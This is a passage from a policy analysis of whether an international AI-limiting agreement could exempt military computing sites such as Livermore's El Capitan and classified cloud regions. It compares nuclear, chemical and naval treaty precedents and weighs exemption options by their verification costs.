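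The offer excludes facilities associated with activities "with direct national security significance", and the United States alone decides which those are. The United States gives the IAEA a list of eligible sites and can remove sites from it. The agency chooses which of the listed sites to inspect, and has selected only a handful at a time out of a few hundred.

If an AI agreement copied this exclusion, both kinds of site would be completely exempt, because Livermore and a Top Secret cloud region plainly have direct national security significance. The exclusion has done little harm in the nuclear case because the treaty already permits the United States to have nuclear weapons, and inspectors were never trying to prove that it had none. An agreement to limit AI, by contrast, would bind both sides, and a large excluded site could hold exactly what the other side had given up. The safeguards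 agreement is therefore a poor model for any exemption without a firm cap on size.

A more useful precedent under the same arrangement is the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States makes parts for nuclear weapons. In the 1990s it let IAEA inspectors monitor weapons uranium there that it no longer needed. The uranium was in a separate vault and in a form that did not reveal any weapons design. Foreign inspectors can therefore work inside a weapons complex if the host separates what they inspect from everything else. A laboratory could do the same with a machine that ran only AI models, but not with El Capitan as it is now.

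### Laboratories or companies as hosts

Some people might still expect the laboratories to be better hosts than cloud companies, because the laboratories have dealt with arms control for decades. Los Alamos and Livermore scientists worked beside their Soviet counterparts in 1988, when each superpower measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. In 2000, Los Alamos showed Russian experts a device that measured a real plutonium weapon component behind an information barrier. The device used lights to show whether the component met agreed criteria, without revealing the measurements. This is very similar to what verifiers want from a trusted computer that reports only whether a site has kept to its limits.

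The laboratories also have escorts and security officers who know what a visitor may see, and they belong to the government, which can speak for the United States. A cloud company would have to set up much of this from scratch. Its managers might also worry more about revealing commercial secrets than the government did about revealing military ones.

But much of that experience is old. Under START I, the two sides carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years, according to Scher and colleagues, mostly at missile, bomber and submarine bases rather than at the laboratories. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. The laboratories have even less experience of hosting Chinese visitors. Their technical exchanges with Chinese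 weapons scientists in the 1990s ended amid American accusations of nuclear espionage.

Companies can learn to receive inspectors too, as American chemical firms have done for more than two decades under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Hosts can also build on existing inspection practice. A study from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which researches nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden, draws on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. A cloud company already lets outside assessors examine its security, and it could build a data hall with inspection in mind.

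On balance, the laboratories' experience does not make up for the secrets on their machines. Experienced staff can give inspectors a better tour of El Capitan, but they still can't show them the simulations. The experience could be more valuable if NNSA lent its escorts and information-barrier specialists to a cloud company, because inspectors would be allowed to check more in the company's AI halls.

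## What rules could an agreement set for exempt sites?

If El Capitan were exempt from monitoring, no rule could guarantee compliance with the draft agreement's training limits, because the machine is about 550 times too large. Negotiators would have to decide how much risk of a violation to accept and what to ask for in return. They could refuse all exemptions, list particular exempt sites, cap the total exempt capacity, exempt certain kinds of work, or require sites to be declared but not inspected.

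### What the proposals say about militaries

The draft by Scher and colleagues contains no military exemption. Its technical body may authorise exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe". That last category is open-ended, but it would suit a weapons programme poorly because the body's director would have to judge the work safe, the largest training runs would stay under international oversight, and either the United States or China could veto the decision.

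Scher and colleagues propose lighter checks for military sites, with more automation and less access for foreign inspectors. They expect some militaries and intelligence agencies to want no monitoring at all, but still insist on verifying that these data centres do no dangerous AI work. They concede that treating sites differently might look unfair.

The draft's voting rules could nevertheless create an exemption by accident. A challenge inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, and the first two members are the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own cloud region. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a related text on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of the institute's leaders. The text avoids this problem by letting a majority of a fifteen-member council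 approve an inspection.

Harack and colleagues are more willing to compromise at the start. They suggest that a state could ask to exempt a small number of sites or workloads from some kinds of scrutiny, with limits that tighten over time. Rivals would learn something from the number and size of these requests alone, such as how much of a country's computing goes to military AI.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that verifying government and military AI development could matter even more than verifying commercial development. They imagine air-gapped military data centres that release only minimal statements of compliance, generated by trusted hardware beside the chips. Scher and Thiergart would exempt only sites incapable of large training runs, regardless of who owns them or what they are for. El Capitan would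 not qualify for that exemption.

None of these proposals offers militaries a permanent exemption from the limits themselves.

### Would states sign without an exemption?

The main argument for exemptions is that governments will refuse to sign without them, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI supports this. It excludes national defence, and its parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The United States signed it on those terms. An agreement that sent Chinese officials to count chips at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory would be more intrusive than a convention mainly about human rights, so American negotiators would be unlikely to ask for narrower exemptions.

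A limited exemption could also be worth accepting if the alternative is no agreement, which would leave every chip in both countries unmonitored. El Capitan has only about 4% as much computing power as the largest commercial site, so an agreement that exempted it could still cover most of the world's AI chips.

The objection is that the exempt part could be used to do what the agreement forbids. If everyone else had stopped at 10²⁴ operations, El Capitan could pass that limit in 16 hours without any inspector knowing. Even if the United States never cheated, China would have to plan for the possibility and would probably want an exempt site of the same size.

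States will sometimes sign an agreement that has no military exemption. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers military sites, and nearly every country has joined it. But most governments had little use for chemical weapons by the 1990s, whereas the Pentagon is adopting AI quickly. The demand for exemptions therefore seems real, although governments may be asking for more than their current work requires.

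### No exemption

Even without an exemption, both kinds of site could do most of what they are publicly known to do, because the draft lets people keep running existing models. Staff could keep using o3 on Venado and the models already in the classified clouds.

They could do some training too, because the draft requires no approval for runs below 10²² operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A laboratory that fine-tuned a model with a trillion weights could therefore use

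10²² / (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 billion tokens

This is more than a billion words, probably enough for a very large collection of weapons reports. For a bigger run, the laboratory would have to give the technical body access to all its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present and approve the run in writing. NNSA could not accept these conditions for Restricted Data, so 10²² operations would in practice be the limit for fine-tuning on nuclear secrets.

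Physics simulations would be a bigger problem for El Capitan than AI. The draft requires owners to switch off their chips if the technical body can't get enough assurance that the chips are free of prohibited work. Inspectors can't reliably distinguish a weapons simulation from a training run without seeing secrets. Under a strict reading, the United States would therefore have to shut down El Capitan, the main computer behind its nuclear stockpile. The United States could veto the decision, but China could then do the same for one of its own machines.

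A Top Secret cloud region would be easier to check if its operator kept AI chips in halls that only run already-trained models. The region's growth would matter less than under the other rules, because every new hall would be subject to the same limits.

Either kind of site could try to get around the rule by splitting its training into smaller runs. Ten runs of just under 10²² operations, each starting from the weights the previous run produced, add up to nearly 10²³. The other parties would need to see a record of which weights each run started from, and some evidence that the record was complete.

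### A closed list of sites

Under a closed list, the parties would name every exempt site when they signed, and everything else would be open to monitoring. The United States could list El Capitan and Venado without revealing much. Both machines could then do any work, including training above the limits, unless the list came with conditions.

An exemption list that named a building or a machine would still let computing capacity grow. If the list named Livermore's computing building, the laboratory could install a second machine there, which it already has the electricity to run. If the list named El Capitan, the laboratory could replace the machine's chips and keep the name. Replacing each chip with one four times as fast as an H100 would take El Capitan from 44,100 H100-equivalents to about 178,000.

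A list of exempt sites would have to state each site's capacity as well as its name. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a good model. Scher and colleagues cite it because the naval powers exchanged lists of their largest warships with the tonnage of each, named the ships they would scrap, and agreed to notify each other of replacements.

The clause on replacing old machines would be the hardest to negotiate. Los Alamos expects two new machines in 2027 and 2028, and a closed list would exclude them unless the parties amended it. The draft agreement requires consensus for amendments, so China could block an exemption for the successor to an American weapons computer. The United States would want an automatic right to replace old machines, while China would want each replacement to be no more powerful than the original.

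A Top Secret cloud region is hard to list as an exempt site because its name covers whatever the company has installed there. The entry would need to specify the halls and the number of chips, and the company would need permission to add more. Intelligence agencies would dislike this because they sometimes need capacity quickly and may not want to confirm that a particular hall exists.

Harack and colleagues describe cryptographic escrow, a way to list a secret site without naming it at first. The host writes down the site's location and contents and publishes a short code computed from that text. Nobody can work out the text from the code. When the host later reveals the text, anyone can check that it matches the code, so the host can't change the text without being caught. The original text could still be false, and nobody would find out until the host revealed it. The other party would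 therefore need the right to open some entries at random and visit those sites.

### A cap on exempt capacity

A cap would let each party exempt a fixed amount of computing power at sites of its choice. Each party's laboratories and intelligence agencies would have to share that allowance.

If the cap were 50,000 H100-equivalents, El Capitan and Venado would use about 46,700 of it, leaving 3,300. The table shows what happens as other computers are added, assuming 40% utilisation and all the chips working on one run.

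| Exempt computing | H100-equivalents | Against a cap of 50,000 | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan and Venado | 46,700 | 3,300 to spare | 15 hours |
| With the laboratories' three smaller AMD machines | 53,300 | 3,300 over | 13 hours |
| El Capitan, Venado and a second machine of El Capitan's size | 90,800 | 40,800 over | 8 hours |
| El Capitan, Venado and a tenth of Amazon's plan | 129,700 | 79,700 over | 5 hours |

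About 825 new chips, each four times as fast as an H100, would use up the remaining 3,300 H100 equivalents. That is eleven or twelve of the 72-chip racks that Nvidia now sells. NNSA would have to retire El Capitan to make room for a successor of similar power, and the intelligence agencies would get almost nothing. NNSA and the agencies would both press for a higher cap within a year or two. The cap might simply rise with American purchases, and China would be free to build to the same level.

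Better algorithms, by contrast, are a reason to lower the cap. To offset a threefold gain each year, the cap would have to fall to about 16,700 after one year, 5,600 after two and 1,900 after three. Venado alone would then exceed it. Restrictions on algorithmic research might slow this decline, but an exempt laboratory would be an obvious place to continue the research.

Even the original cap is far too high to prevent forbidden training. For a run of 10²⁴ operations to take a full year at 40% utilisation, a site could have no more than

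10²⁴ / (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 31.6 million seconds) ≈ 80 H100-equivalents

Under the more generous assumptions of Scher and colleagues, the answer is 32. El Capitan is about 550 times the higher figure. A cap that admits the laboratories' machines would be too high to make a forbidden run impractical.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's cap works much better. Each member may hold up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medical and protective purposes. That is tiny compared with the arsenals the convention eliminated, since the United States and Russia each declared tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. A similarly small allowance for AI might be a few dozen chips for testing defences, far fewer than NNSA would ask for.

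A cap does have one real attraction, which is that other parties might check it without entering an exempt site. Aarne and Petrie think that good tracking of the chip supply chain would be enough to verify a cap on a country's total data-centre computing. For exempt sites, inspectors could use subtraction:

exempt capacity = all chips delivered − chips in monitored sites − chips destroyed

This would particularly suit a cloud region, because its address could stay secret. But small errors in the totals would produce a large error in the answer. In a country with 10 million H100-equivalents, a 1% error would be 100,000 H100-equivalents, twice the cap.

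### An exemption by purpose

A rule based on purpose would exempt nuclear weapons work, for example, wherever it took place. The exemption would cover nearly everything on El Capitan, including any language model that Livermore trained for weapons designers. That model could probably also write software and find security flaws.

An exemption for nuclear weapons work would do little for most Top Secret cloud customers. It would cover NNSA's Amazon cloud, though, including any chips Amazon added later. If the parties widened the purpose to "national security", every chip in every classified region would be exempt immediately.

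To check a rule on how the computers are used, the other party would need to know what they were working on, which the host would most want to keep secret. The hardware can't determine whether a use is allowed either. Aarne and Petrie point out that whether a use is malicious often depends on what people do with the result, and that a chip would have difficulty detecting even whether it was controlling a drone.

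A technical restriction might help limit AI training on El Capitan. Weapons simulations rely mainly on 64-bit numbers, while AI training uses 16-bit or smaller ones. The draft would let the technical body restrict the number formats that chips may use. El Capitan's published 64-bit peak is 2.79 quintillion operations per second, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. If the machine could do only 64-bit arithmetic, it would need about ten days for 10²⁴ operations, or five if its matrix units ran at full speed. The restriction would therefore slow training greatly but still permit a forbidden run. It would also end most of the laboratory's own AI work on the machine, and nobody has shown that such a lock on existing chips would withstand their owner's attempts to remove it.

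The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the best-known exclusion of this kind. Article 2 exempts AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies regardless of where the system is located or who runs it, so private contractors can qualify too. Such a rule would treat El Capitan and a Top Secret cloud region the same way.

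The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. According to the Act's preamble, the law still covers a system that its supplier offers for both military and civilian purposes. If someone later uses a military system for policing or humanitarian work, the law applies to that use. An AI agreement could adopt the same rule for models, so that a company could not train a model under a military exemption and then sell it to the public without bringing it back under the limits.

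In other respects the Act is a bad guide. Its exclusion has no cap, and a government doesn't have to tell anyone how many systems fall under it. This is workable because the Act mainly regulates products and the harm they do to people, and an army's unregulated chatbot doesn't make a civilian hiring program any less safe. But under an agreement that limits how powerful AI can become, a single excluded training run could produce a model more powerful than anyone else is allowed to build.

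### Declared but not inspected

The parties could instead require a site to appear in the register and obey every limit, but exempt it from foreign inspection. El Capitan could run its simulations and existing models, and NNSA would report its chips every 90 days. The same would apply to a Top Secret cloud region, although its owner would have to disclose growth that it would rather hide. Neither site could lawfully train above the limits, but the other parties would mostly have to rely on the host's word that it was complying.

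Nuclear safeguards include a similar arrangement. Countries without nuclear weapons must place their nuclear material under IAEA inspection. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty bans them only from having nuclear explosives, so they may build nuclear-powered submarines. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's 1972 model agreement lets a state withdraw uranium from inspection for such a military use.

The state must first tell the IAEA what the activity is and promise not to use the nuclear material for weapons. The two then agree on the period or circumstances in which inspections will stop. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material, and inspections resume once the material returns to peaceful use. The agency helps set the timing and reporting terms, but it can't veto the military activity or demand classified knowledge of it.

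No state used the provision in its first fifty years. Australia and Brazil, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, have since opened talks with the IAEA. Critics worry about the precedent because the reactors Australia will receive use weapons-grade uranium. The three governments involved answer that the reactors will come as sealed, welded units and that nobody could remove the fuel without disabling the submarine.

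An AI agreement could copy the reporting rules almost word for word. A government would state the number and type of chips it was withdrawing from inspection, and for how long, without describing what they would be used for. This would suit a cloud region, where the provider could move a known number of racks into a classified hall and later bring them out. El Capitan's chips, by contrast, would probably stay exempt for the machine's whole life.

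The comparison with uranium fails because counting returned chips wouldn't show whether a laboratory had used them to train a forbidden model. A state that returns all its uranium can't also have made a bomb from it, but a laboratory could return every chip intact and keep the weights of a model it had trained on them.

It might help to seal military AI chips in shipping containers, as Harack and colleagues suggest. Both sides would inspect a container at a shared facility, and the host would then take it to a secret location. Equipment inside would keep reporting that nobody had tampered with the chips and that their work obeyed the rules. If the signal stopped for too long, the host would have to bring the container back for inspection.

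Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative and describe some strange ways to defeat it, such as setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and working out the container's position from when its sensors reacted. Repairs would also be slow, since technicians could not open a container without the other side. The idea might still suit an intelligence agency that needed a few hundred chips to run a model, but it would not suit El Capitan, which fills a hall and needs constant maintenance.

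They also suggest that this option could be safer if militaries ran finished models in the hidden containers but did all major training in large data centres at known locations. A state that broke the agreement would then risk attacks on its training sites, but its forces would keep the AI they were already using. This might make an enemy less tempted to strike first. An equivalent rule for the classified clouds would exempt only inference and keep network links between groups of chips slow, to make large training runs difficult. Livermore could not accept those links on El Capitan, because its simulations need fast connections across the whole machine.

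Any of these exemptions could have an expiry date. The draft already provides for a review conference every three years, and an exemption could end at each conference unless both the United States and China renewed it. The host would then have to explain why it still needed the exemption, and the other party would not have to prove abuse. NNSA would probably object that it can't plan a weapons computer around an exemption that might end in three years. A cloud company could adapt more easily, because it could move the chips to commercial customers if the exemption ended.
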